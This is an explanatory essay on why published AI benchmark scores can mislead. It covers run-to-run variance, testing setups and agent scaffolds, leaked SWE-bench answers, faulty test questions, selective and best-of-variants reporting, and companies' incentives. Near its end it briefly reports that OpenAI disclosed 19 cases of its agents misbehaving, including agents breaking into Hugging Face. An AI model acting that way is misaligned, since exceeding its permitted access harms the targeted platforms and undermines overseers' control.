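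Suppose a model always gets 62% of the questions right, always gets 8% wrong, and has an independent 50% chance on each of the other 30%. Its average score will be 77%. The uncertain 30% is about 59 questions, so the number it gets right typically varies by √59 × 0.5, or a little under 4 questions, which is about 2 percentage points for a single run. Averaging 16 runs reduces the variation to about half a point, and two testers who both did this would rarely differ by more than 1.4 points.

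So if companies published the results of each run, a comparison could be much more sensitive than the one in the table. On the same assumptions, the 2.8-point gap for Llama 4 Maverick would be too large to put down to chance. The cause might be different settings, or the company might have reported one lucky run, but there's no way to tell without the individual runs.

*Close, But How Close?* looked for the same kind of bias on more tests. Its methods page, *How We Built This*, describes matching developers' published scores with scores from independent testers, up to March 2026. In its example, a model called MiMo-V2-Flash scored 83.7% on GPQA Diamond according to its developer and 83.5% according to Artificial Analysis. The researchers describe this 0.2-point gap as typical of the average they found.

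That only loosely supports the same conclusion as the GPQA comparison. An average near zero can hide big gaps in both directions. The researchers set aside pairs of scores with unusually large differences in case they were data-entry errors, but any real exaggerations of that size would have been set aside too. Only 15 benchmarks had enough matching data, and the researchers' own audit found 27 problems with the method, including arbitrary cut-offs for what to exclude. They also point out that the method can't detect whether a company trained its model on the test questions.

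### How the settings move a score

Disagreements between testers often come from differences in setup. Even a multiple-choice test can be set up in different ways. The four widely used GPQA Diamond harnesses compared in Epoch AI's newsletter all word their instructions differently. Their default temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are, is 0.5 in two of them, 0 in one and 1 in the other.

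To find out whether this mattered, the newsletter's writers ran one of OpenAI's open-weight models (which anyone can download) with different prompts and temperatures. The average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but with only 198 questions the differences weren't statistically significant, and scores varied about as much when the writers kept the settings the same. For a modern reasoning model on a simple test, the exact prompt probably doesn't matter much.

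The choice of host can matter more. Many companies host open-weight models and rent out access, and their copies don't all work equally well. Epoch AI ran several of these models on GPQA Diamond through different hosts, keeping everything else the same. Some hosts returned errors because they limited traffic. Others returned empty or unfinished answers, or allowed less text than they advertised. One didn't receive the instruction on how hard the model should think, so performance was the same at the low, medium and high settings.

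Each of these faults can turn a right answer into a wrong one. If a model would score 80% but one request in ten fails, and the tester counts failures as wrong answers, the score drops to 72%. The newsletter's experiment used this rule, after up to three retries of each failed question. Epoch doesn't normally use it for the scores on its public site, where it tries to clear all errors first. But not every outside tester will be as careful, and cut-off answers are easy to miss.

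The computing budget has a similar effect. One of the models in the experiment, gpt-oss 120B, needs more than 32,000 tokens to do GPQA Diamond properly, and some hosts set a lower limit. A score from one of those hosts would reflect the limit as much as the model's ability. Access to tools also affects scores, as it did for Claude Fable 5.1 on Humanity's Last Exam.

Most of these mistakes lower scores. Very few make a model look better than it is, though a web search that turns up the answers can. Outsiders may also put less effort into getting the best out of a model, so an outside score a few points below the company's is weak evidence of exaggeration. The problem is worst in the first weeks after a release, when readers most want an independent score. Epoch found that hosts served a newer model noticeably less well than an established one, and says such faults usually get fixed over time.

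### Most scores have a single source

Careful reruns cover only a few well-known tests. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that collects published results and shows what information is missing from them. The system held 101,955 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. For 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score.

Scores from two sources are rarely available to compare. Of nearly 50,000 combinations, about 900 had scores from more than one party, and only 180 had scores from both the developer and an outsider. The remaining 98.2% had scores from only one party, but in many cases that party was an outsider, such as an academic leaderboard. Reuel and colleagues put reporting by the developer alone at 15.1% for agent benchmarks, 12.5% for general ones and 0.8% for safety ones. The database also includes thousands of models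 that few people use.

How often sources disagree depends on which cases are counted. Reuel and colleagues report that scores differed by more than 5% in only 7.2% of the combinations with more than one source. But among 181 cases in which more than one organization had reported on the same metric, the share was 51.9%. The second figure is probably more useful, because scores can only be compared if they measure the same thing.

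A little of that disagreement will be chance. In the invented example above, two testers who each ran the model once would differ by more than 5 points about 7% of the time. Chance can't explain half of all cases, so the setups presumably differed a great deal. The 181 cases also include outsiders who disagree with other outsiders, so we can't tell how often companies had the higher score. This looks much less reassuring than Epoch's result on GPQA Diamond, but both results can be right if testers agree on a simple test they all know well and disagree on many others.

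Readers usually can't find out why two scores differ. Reuel and colleagues checked whether each result came with the most basic information needed to repeat it, including the temperature and the maximum length of the answers. At least one item was missing for 96.5% of results. For the 180 combinations that both a developer and an outsider had reported, the outsiders' records had 16.6% of the basic fields filled in on average, and the developers' had 0.0%.

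The zero probably overstates how secretive companies are. Part of the database comes from standard testing software, which outsiders often use and which can record settings automatically. Companies tend to describe their settings in prose, deep inside long documents. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1, for instance, gives the effort level and token limit for Humanity's Last Exam. So the result shows that developers' settings rarely reach the places where people compare scores, not that companies never disclose them. Outsiders' records are also incomplete, with five sixths of their fields empty.

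### Why agent tests are harder to reproduce

Agreement on GPQA Diamond may not carry over to tests of agents, which now account for many headline claims. In a question set like GPQA Diamond, the model reads a question and picks an answer, while an agent works through a long task and the score partly measures its scaffold.

SWE-bench Verified, for example, tests agents on 500 problems in real software. Epoch AI reports in its newsletter that changing only the scaffold moved GPT-5's score by up to 11% and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%. The standard error of a 70% score on 500 problems is about 2 points. The choice of scaffold can therefore shift a score several times more than the chance selection of problems does, and averaging more runs won't remove the difference.

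Long tasks also magnify small differences. Suppose a task takes 50 steps and a mistake at any step ruins it. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%, of such tasks. If a slightly worse tool cuts its reliability to 98% per step, the agent will finish only 36%. Real agents can often notice a mistake and recover, so the effect is usually smaller. But a fault too minor to affect a multiple-choice test can still lower an agent's score by many points.

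The way an agent connects to the model can also affect its score. MiniMax, another Chinese developer, reported a 23-point difference on a test called tau-bench depending on whether testers used its own interface or a standard one that works with many companies' models. An outsider comparing many models would naturally choose the standard interface and get a far lower score without being careless. Tau-bench also uses a second model to play the user whom the agent is supposed to help, so testers who pick different models for that part give the agent different tests.

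The computer environment in which the agent works can also affect the results. When OpenAI tested its o3 and o4-mini models on SWE-bench Verified, it ran only 477 of the 500 problems because it had trouble with the infrastructure. If a model solved 334 of those 477, or 70%, its score on the full test could be anything from 66.8% to 71.4%, depending on how it would have done on the missing 23. Readers can calculate this range only because OpenAI disclosed how many problems it ran.

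An outsider who wants to compare models will usually put them all in the same simple scaffold. A company that wants to show the most its model can do will use its best product as the scaffold, as Anthropic and OpenAI both do for Terminal-Bench. The company's score could easily be ten points higher even if neither side made a mistake. A customer who plans to use that product should probably give more weight to the company's figure, while someone who plans to build a different agent on the same model would learn more from the outsider's.

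An outsider would have to rerun the agent with the company's scaffold, tools, time limits and budget to tell an honest difference of this kind from an exaggeration. An evaluation plan and a statement of the evaluation's limits would help with this, but Reuel and colleagues found neither for any agent result in their database, whether it came from a company or an outsider.

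## Leaked tests, tuning and selective reporting

A score that outsiders can reproduce may still be misleading if the test answers were in the model's training data, the questions are faulty, or the company published only its best results.

### Leaked answers

Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes test questions or answers, either exact or reworded. It can easily happen by accident, because companies train models on much of the public internet, where people post and discuss benchmarks.

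SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 software problems, shows how hard this is to avoid. Each problem comes from a real bug report or request in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the report and the code from before a programmer fixed it, and must write its own fix. Hidden tests then check that the fix works and that nothing else has broken. But the programmer's fix is public too, so a company that trains a model on open-source code will probably include some of the answers in the training data.

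OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how OpenAI looked for leaks. Staff gave GPT-5 each task along with the programmer's fix, and had it question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to draw out any information they already had about the task. GPT-5 had 15 turns and could change its approach as it went. Another model graded how much information came out, and a further check made sure GPT-5 hadn't given away the answer. People then reviewed the strong examples that OpenAI published.

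All three models could reproduce parts of some fixes or task descriptions. Claude Opus 4.5 gave the right file and function and repeated a programmer's comment word for word. Gemini 3 Flash produced the corrected lines of code and their line numbers from little more than a task's ID. GPT-5.2, given part of the problem description, produced the two lines a programmer had added to Django, a tool for building websites.

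OpenAI calls that last answer exact, but the model put the two lines too early in the function, where they would reject some valid logins, such as those that supply an email address instead of a username. It had evidently memorized the wording of the fix without all of the logic, and a model with such partial memory might still fail the task.

OpenAI doesn't say how many tasks showed strong contamination. It reports evidence that models do better on problems they have seen, but not how much better. The best clue to the size of the effect is that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only" that the task description didn't clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning includes a comment that Django may have added this parameter around version 4.1 or 4.2, which suggests that the model was drawing on Django's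 release notes.

If the model solved all 31 tasks from memory, those tasks alone added 6.2 points to its score. The true contribution of memory could be lower, since some of the 31 may have been good guesses, or higher, since memory may also have helped with easier tasks.

An independent rerun won't necessarily expose any of this. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, Epoch gives models no network access during the test and deletes the part of each project's history that contains the human fix. These are sensible precautions against a model looking up the answer, but they can't remove what it learned in training.

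Searching the training data would be more informative than questioning the model, but the leading companies don't publish theirs. Even a search can miss leaks, because software that looks for long runs of matching words won't find a question if someone has changed its names, numbers and sentence order.

### Training toward a known test

A company can keep every test question out of its training data and still raise a model's score on a particular test by training it on practice problems from similar projects, in the same format. In *The Benchmark Trap*, Branford and Kraft (2026) describe an assumption that developers get high scores on SWE-bench by choosing training examples that closely resemble the test. They think the effect is similar to memorization, but they don't measure how common the practice is.

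Tuning of this kind is harder to condemn than leaked answers, because a model trained on thousands of Django bugs probably does become better at fixing them. But the score misleads people who treat it as a measure of software engineering in general. SWE-bench Verified contains only Python projects, so a model could improve a great deal on it without getting any better at Java.

A company that has the test could do either of these things, and this caused a dispute over FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very hard math problems. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25% on it, when no earlier model had scored more than 2%. The public then learned that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and had access to most of its problems and solutions. According to Branford and Kraft, OpenAI and Epoch had agreed to keep their partnership quiet until o3's release, and OpenAI's promise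 not to train on the problems was only verbal.

Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI acknowledged that Epoch should have been more open, and said it was holding back some FrontierMath problems that OpenAI hadn't seen. Nat McAleese, a researcher at OpenAI, said the company hadn't used FrontierMath to guide o3's development.

Branford and Kraft go too far in writing that such behavior "invalidates the very idea of AI evaluation", because access to a test isn't evidence of training on it. But OpenAI's arrangement did leave readers with only the company's word on the most important question, whether it had trained on the test. The public version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025, lower than OpenAI had reported. The gap doesn't show that OpenAI had cheated, since the company had tested an earlier version of o3 with much more computing power, and Epoch had changed the set of problems.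 A fairer check would compare one model's scores on problems the company had seen and equally hard problems it hadn't.

### Flawed questions

Some tests mark correct answers wrong. OpenAI audited the 138 problems in SWE-bench Verified that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%).

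In 49 of these, the tests required details that the task description didn't mention. One task was to improve Pylint, a tool for checking Python code, and its tests failed any solution without a function named "get_annotation", though a programmer could easily do the job without using that name. Another 26 problems had tests for extra features. In one case, the original programmer had fixed three bugs in a math library at once. The task described only one of them, but the tests checked all three.

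The 59.4% applies only to problems that o3 had trouble with. The 82 faulty problems make up 16.4% of the whole benchmark, and there may be more among the 362 that OpenAI didn't audit. A model that solved everything except those 82 would score 83.6%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, which left little room for real improvement. A model could have scored well above 83.6% only if it had guessed or memorized some unstated requirements.

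OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. The next day, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, agreed that many of the old benchmark's tasks were broken but objected to the replacement. OpenAI later audited SWE-Bench Pro and retracted its recommendation. Its report, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, says that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, found 200 broken tasks, and a separate team of engineers found 249.

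Frontier models' scores on this benchmark had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solves every sound task gets only 70%, so at least 10 points of the top score must have come from broken tasks. The engineers' count of broken tasks was higher, which raises that minimum to 14 points. Part of the explanation is that some lax tests let incomplete fixes pass, but the engineers named this as the main fault in only 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks. Models must therefore have passed some tasks that were broken in other ways, perhaps by working out the missing requirements from nearby code or by remembering them. OpenAI had also found some contamination in this benchmark, though it was rarer and less severe than in SWE-bench Verified.

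These audits count in OpenAI's favor, because the company published serious faults in a benchmark it had helped to make and then in one it had recommended. They also show that careful experts can miss a lot. Three engineers had independently checked each problem for such faults before it went into SWE-bench Verified.

Older tests have errors as well. MMLU is a large multiple-choice exam that companies have used for years to show how much their models know. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) reports that Liang Yue and Eric Vance, at the University of Colorado Boulder, ran 12 models on 5,406 of its questions and found 63 wrong answer keys, or 1.2%. So few errors hardly affect a comparison between a model that scores 60% and one that scores 80%, but they could determine which of two models near the top comes first.

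Errors in a test can also put a weaker model ahead of a stronger one, as Stanford (2025) warns. Suppose a test has 100 questions and five of the official answers are wrong. A model that answers every question correctly will score 95%. A weaker model that gets 92 of the other 95 right, but has memorized the five wrong official answers, will score 97%.

Epoch AI started a project called Benchmark Reviews to provide consistent information on benchmark quality (Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*, October 8). In a new batch of eight reviews, it graded one benchmark as Verified and three as Flawed, and didn't have enough information to judge the other four (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*, October 23). The sample is small and Epoch chose it, so it doesn't show how common flaws are in general. But even a specialist group couldn't determine whether half of these benchmarks were sound, and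 an ordinary reader of a launch post would have much less information.

### Choosing which results to print

Companies test their models on many more benchmarks than they can fit in a launch post. Their choice of which results to include can make one of two equally good models look better.

Suppose two companies' models are equally good on average across twenty benchmarks. The gap between their scores varies from one benchmark to the next with a standard deviation of 5 points, and either model is equally likely to lead. If one company publishes only the five benchmarks where its model does best, it will show an average lead of about 6 points. An outsider who reruns those five will find the same lead, because the model really is better at them. The outsider would have to run the other fifteen to discover that the models are equal overall.

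Readers can rarely prove that a company has reported its results selectively, since they don't see what it left out. One possible sign is a benchmark that the company reported for its last model but not for its new one. The company may have a good reason, as OpenAI did when it stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified and explained why in detail, but an unexplained omission is more suspicious. Readers can also check results from testers such as Artificial Analysis, which also choose which tests to report but run the same ones on every model.

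### Reporting the best of several variants

A company may also train several versions of a model, test them all, and report the highest score. If the versions differ in ability, this is a reasonable way to find the best one. But the version that scores highest has usually had some luck too, so its score tends to be too high.

Suppose a company tests ten variants of a model and reports only the highest score. All ten would score 70% on a very large test, but each measurement has a standard error of 3 points, and the errors are independent and normally distributed. The chance that all ten errors are below *t* standard errors is Φ(*t*)¹⁰, where Φ(*t*) is the chance that any one of them is. From this formula, the largest error averages 1.54 standard errors, or about 4.6 points. The company will therefore report about 74.6% on average, for a variant that is no better than the other nine.

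The number of variants matters less than the precision of the tests. The best score is about 1.7 points too high on average with two variants, and 6 points too high with 27. If the company repeated its tests until the standard error fell to 1 point, the best of ten would be only about 1.5 points too high. The problem is also smaller when the variants differ in ability. If their true scores vary with a standard deviation of 3 points, the winner's score will be about 3.3 points too high, but the winner will also be about 3.3 points better than the average variant.

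Reruns can detect this kind of inflation, unlike the effect of memorized answers, because the winner's luck won't carry over to a new measurement. But the rerun has to be precise, and Epoch AI's GPQA comparison, for example, could easily have missed an inflation of 4.6 points.

Meta's release of Llama 4 in April 2025 is the best-known case involving model variants. Meta advertised a very high ranking on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. It earned that ranking with an "experimental" version that it had tuned for conversation. People who downloaded Llama 4 got a different version, which ranked far lower when the site tested it. Meta had mentioned in its announcement that the score came from an experimental version, and said it tries out many variants. It also denied a separate rumor that it had trained the models on test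 questions.

Later that month Singh, Nan, Wang and colleagues published *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), which found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on Chatbot Arena before the release. They objected that the site let a few large companies do this and publish only the results they liked. The site's operators replied that companies that chose to submit fewer models weren't being treated unfairly. This may answer the complaint about fairness, but it doesn't make the highest of 27 scores more accurate. If the variants had all been equally good, the top one would have scored about two standard errors too high by chance. The variants presumably differed in quality, so luck probably explains only part of the score. Readers were misled more because the score belonged to a model they couldn't download.

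In January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, said in an interview that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit". Branford and Kraft also quote him as saying that the team used different models for different benchmarks to get better results, and they treat the remark as an admission of manipulation. LeCun had been senior enough to know, and his remark fits what outsiders had already found on Chatbot Arena. But it was brief, he made it after leaving Meta, and he didn't name the other benchmarks involved.

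### What the remedies catch and miss

In Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), Moritz Hardt, who has written a book on benchmarks, describes them as fundamentally broken but not beyond repair. Most proposed repairs deal with only one or two of the problems.

The usual response to leaks is to keep the questions secret, since a company can't train on questions it has never had. OpenAI favors tests that experts write privately, such as its own GDPVal, where trained reviewers grade the work, though it says this takes a lot of resources. But if a model runs only on the company's computers, the tester has to send the questions there, and the company could save them. Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to find mistakes. Other people were able to document broken tasks in SWE-bench Verified before OpenAI published its audit because the tasks were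 public. A company can also submit ten variants of a model to a secret test and publish the best score as easily as it can with a public one.

Public tests have weaker protections. OpenAI recommends putting the files behind a password or adding a canary string, an unusual sequence of characters that lets developers find the files and filter them out of their training data. A canary string works only if developers filter for it and everyone who copies the questions also copies the string. It would have done little to protect SWE-bench Verified, because the answers are in the projects' own code.

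Testers can also write new questions after a model's training ends. Epoch AI did something similar with the strategy video game Slay the Spire. The game is nearly a decade old, so models have learned a lot about it from the internet. Mantell and Stewart report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra won 17% of its games at the hardest setting. To find out how much prior knowledge mattered, the researchers also tested the model on the sequel, released in 2026, and it won 35%.

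The sequel's hardest setting is easier, so these two figures alone don't show whether the model relied on memorized advice. But top human players win an estimated 85% of games in the original and about 95% in the sequel. The model therefore won about a fifth as often as the best humans in the original and more than a third as often in the sequel. If it had depended heavily on memorized advice about the original, it should have done worse in the sequel relative to humans. The comparison is imperfect because knowledge of the first game probably helps with the second, and the human figures are estimates. Most benchmarks don't have human results on both an old and a new version, which makes it hard to tell whether a lower score on new questions comes from contamination or from harder questions.

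New questions are expensive, and they stop being new once people have used and discussed them. They also don't reveal tuning if they keep the old format, because a model trained on thousands of similar problems will do well on the new ones too.

Selective reporting needs a different remedy. Before testing, a company could state which benchmarks it will report, which settings it will use, how many variants it will try and how many times it will run each. Readers would then notice a missing result and could allow for luck when a score was the best of ten. The company could also remove that luck by choosing the best variant on one set of runs, then testing it again and publishing only the new score. In the example with ten equal variants, this would bring the average published score back to 70%.

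Stating the runs in advance doesn't fix leaked answers or broken questions, and outsiders can't confirm that a company didn't run the tests privately first. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* proposes that outside auditors should be responsible for every benchmark score in a model release, as they already are for some safety tests. The auditors would ideally be nonprofits with several sources of funding and no company representatives on their boards. A company then couldn't choose the luckiest of its official runs, but it could still practice on a public benchmark as often as it liked before the auditors arrived.

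In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) puts more of the burden on the people who run the leaderboards, who would have to publish any audit results, the unstated requirements in their tests, their checks for leaks, and a second score on any cleaner subset of the tasks. The second score can change the ranking. Suppose model A solves 400 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, including 31 of the 82 that OpenAI found faulty, and model B solves 390 but none of the faulty ones. Model A leads by 80% to 78% on the full benchmark, but model B leads by 93% to 88% on the 418 problems that remain after the faulty ones are removed.

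But that subset wouldn't be entirely clean. OpenAI audited only problems that o3 had trouble solving, so it was unlikely to find tests that were too easy to pass. Any such tests among the other 362 problems would still be in the subset and would give models credit for incomplete work.

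## What companies gain from overstating or understating capability

An AI company gains from high scores when selling a model and can gain from low ones when arguing that the model is safe. It often does both in the same week, for different readers. Anyone allowing for bias in a claim therefore needs to know what kind of document it comes from.

### Selling the model

Companies benefit from publishing high scores in launch posts because they attract researchers, customers and investors. Competition adds to the pressure, since a leading score may last only a few weeks. In June 2026, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* put Anthropic ahead of OpenAI and SpaceX but warned that the lead "could be fleeting". Axios didn't expect one company to take the whole market, but thought momentum would still matter "at the margins".

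Those margins are large. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue grew 47%, from $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $17.0 billion in the third, after growing 144% the quarter before. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) attributes part of the slowdown to a period when Anthropic's models compared less well with its rivals', along with problems over data retention and perhaps seasonal effects. Ten more percentage points of growth would have brought in about $1.2 billion that quarter.

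This is better evidence that companies gain from making good models than that they gain from exaggerating how good their models are. The customers Mowshowitz describes had used the models and disliked some of them, so better reported scores might not have changed their minds. Companies probably gain most from exaggeration in the first days after a launch, before customers have tried the model.

### Arguing that the model is safe

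Risk reports have a different audience, including governments, safety researchers and the company's own board. Much of their argument is about capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a company has said it will add safeguards. The company usually sets the threshold, runs the tests and decides whether the model has crossed it.

Crossing a capability threshold can be expensive. Anthropic said in November 2026 that it had met its threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up its own research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) lists what the company's policy calls for at that point. For instance, Anthropic plans to record all critical development activity and have AI search the records for suspicious behavior by staff or other AI systems. It also plans ambitious security research and more systematic tests of how its models behave.

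All of this takes staff and computing power, but none of it would stop Anthropic from training new models. The policy also recommends tougher measures for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following alone. The company therefore has less reason to deny crossing the threshold than it would if crossing it meant pausing training.

A company can even gain from announcing that its model has crossed a capability threshold. Anthropic has said it originally hoped to use such moments to persuade other companies and governments to act too. A company that wants rules for the whole industry might welcome evidence that its models are dangerous.

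Delaying a release threatens revenue more than adding safeguards does. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for October. Reuters quoted the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). These tests check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, so the case isn't directly about capability. But it shows how much can depend on an internal result, since OpenAI accepted one that stopped a product launch.

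Governments can impose delays too. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and it didn't let them return until July 1. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the episode, along with a government request that led OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6. Anthropic was taking in about $127 million a day that quarter, so losing a tenth of its sales for 19 days would have cost it about $240 million. The episode might make any developer hesitate to advertise how well a model can hack.

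Understating a capability is also risky, because if a company reports that a model can't do something and the model then does it in public, the report becomes evidence against the company. Outsiders also can't easily measure how strong the incentive to report low figures is. METR thought Anthropic's public risk report in August understated how much AI was speeding up the company's research. That fits the incentive, but one case can't show whether companies regularly understate capabilities.

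### What investors can sue over

Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026. To sell them, the company had to file a registration statement, the main securities filing for a new listing. Nobody checks every claim in these filings beforehand, and Anthropic had to state on the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the contents. The pressure to be accurate comes mostly from the consequences a company can face after filing.

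Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets people who bought shares in an offering sue if the registration statement misstated or left out something important. The company is liable even if it made an honest mistake. Directors and the banks that sell the shares can avoid liability by showing that they investigated with reasonable care, which gives them a reason to question what the company writes.

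A misstatement can expose a company to very large claims from investors. The Associated Press, in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), reported a base offering of 980 million shares at $83 each. If news of an important misstatement pushed the price $10 below the offering price, investors could claim up to $9.8 billion, more than half of the company's third-quarter revenue. Anthropic could reduce the damages by proving that something else caused the fall.

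Investors who sue over a launch post usually have to show that the company knew a statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true, and courts tend to dismiss vague praise as ordinary salesmanship.

Successive drafts of Anthropic's filing may reflect this pressure. Zinner compared three versions of a warning about the pace of the company's research. On October 26, Anthropic wrote that it "may not identify" a significant acceleration until after it had happened. In its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed a week later, the company added that it had "in the past not identified" one until afterward.

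That change acknowledged a problem previously described as hypothetical, a distinction that matters in court. In 2023 a federal appeals court let investors sue Facebook for warning that people might misuse its users' data when the company already knew that someone had. Anthropic hasn't explained its amendment. Legal concerns may not have been the only reason for it, since METR published its assessment three days later.

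The law gives companies more reason to overstate risks than to understate them, because investors often sue over bad news that a company left out but hardly ever over a warning that proved unnecessary. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, counted about 94 pages of risk factors in a filing of roughly 300 pages, including a warning that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Such warnings give a company legal protection and carry little legal risk, so they are weak evidence of what it expects.

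Mowshowitz thought the same filing played the danger down "quite a lot". He and Nolan can both be right, because Nolan was comparing Anthropic with ordinary companies that go public, while Mowshowitz was comparing the filing with what Anthropic's own people say elsewhere. For example, Amodei, the chief executive, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, and few investors would guess that from a brief warning about existential risk.

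A difference between how Anthropic's filing and its staff describe the risk could itself become a legal problem. According to The State of AI, a commentary site, both of the company's options had drawbacks. Describing the risk as its staff do would give opponents a signed document calling its main product potentially catastrophic. If the filing used milder language, Anthropic's own head of alignment science would be publicly contradicting it.

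Some claims both please and alarm investors. In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company says it will lose to rivals if the plan fails. News that its research is accelerating would therefore suggest to investors that the plan is working. Under Anthropic's safety policy, the same news is a warning.

### Reasons to say little

A company can also publish fewer figures rather than choose between high and low ones. Securities law encourages this before a company lists its shares. In June, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had submitted a draft filing, using a rule that allows only basic facts about a planned offering.

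Competition is a stronger reason for secrecy. Anthropic told METR that it was redacting information that "could accelerate other AI developers". That concern is plausible, since details of how a company speeds up its research would be valuable to a rival. But the redactions would also hide a weak argument. Zinner points out that Anthropic doesn't say in its filing which future models led it to conclude that it had met its threshold, or how much acceleration it expects from them. Readers can't tell from these omissions whether the hidden evidence is stronger or weaker than the published claim.

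The Trump administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves on safety (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, 2026), but this may be starting to change. On December 3 the White House said that six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). The agreement carries out the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the companies signed with President Trump in September.

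If an auditor can see a company's internal tests, it is riskier for the company to publish one figure and withhold a less convenient one. But the Accord is voluntary, so a company that breaks its promise risks embarrassment more than a penalty. The government's minimum standards for internal controls are also due a month after the deadline for hiring auditors, so companies will choose their auditors before those standards are settled.

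### Whether danger sells

Some critics think AI companies exaggerate the dangers of their products, including the risk of extinction, because this makes the products sound powerful. These critics also argue that frightened lawmakers may pass rules that large companies can afford to follow but start-ups can't. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the California safety law the company had supported exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue.

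Anthropic has also lost business because of its caution. Nolan recounts how the company refused to let the US military use its models for any lawful purpose, since that could include mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Department of War later labeled the company a national security risk. Anthropic warned investors that the dispute could cause it "significant reputational harm" however the courts decide. The harm came from refusing a customer rather than from talking about extinction, but a company that only pretended to worry would probably have given in.

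The filing doesn't fit the critics' theory well. If talk of danger attracted investors, Anthropic would be expected to stress danger most in the document it wrote for them, but Mowshowitz found the talk milder there than elsewhere. The August risk report doesn't fit well either, because a company trying to sound dangerous wouldn't have understated its own acceleration.

Still, the theory may explain some of what companies say to recruits and lawmakers. A frightening statement about future AI deserves some suspicion when it comes without data. But the danger may be real even if a company has a motive to stress it, and that motive has little bearing on whether a model scored 61% or 65% on an exam.

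### What current and former staff report

Employees can see what a company leaves out. David Robinson, who led the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned in October 2026 after three and a half years at the company. He wrote in The Atlantic that AI companies aren't being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI moves from one launch to the next too quickly to take enough care (The News International, *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, 2026). He told NPR that the "culture is broken" (Simon, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

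Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes more of Robinson's argument. OpenAI releases products, looks for problems and then improves its safeguards. Robinson thinks this approach "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures are getting bigger as the systems get more capable.

He complains about haste, not made-up results. That is mildly reassuring about the figures in the reports, because few people were better placed to notice if OpenAI had falsified them. But haste can unintentionally make research less reliable. A team with a week to test a model will run fewer trials and look into fewer odd results than a team with two months, and it may miss abilities as easily as it overstates them.

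Other former employees describe pressure on what OpenAI publishes. In late 2025, The Greek Courier (2025) reported that a member of OpenAI's economic research team had quit rather than keep producing what they saw as advocacy. OpenAI told Wired, which broke the story, that the team does rigorous analysis, including on where AI may cause disruption. A year earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) that communications and lobbying staff had a growing influence over what researchers could publish, and described a "chilling effect" on work about AI's risks. OpenAI didn't respond to Fortune's request for comment.

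Both people thought OpenAI preferred reassuring findings, about jobs in one case and safety in the other. Neither was talking about benchmark scores, and both described only OpenAI. People who resign in protest are also more critical than average, while those who stay often own shares and have a reason to keep quiet. Testimony like this is most useful when it names a specific document or decision that someone else can check.

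### Admissions that hurt the company

People tend to believe admissions that damage the person making them, and AI companies have made quite a few. By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). The best known is the July attack in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

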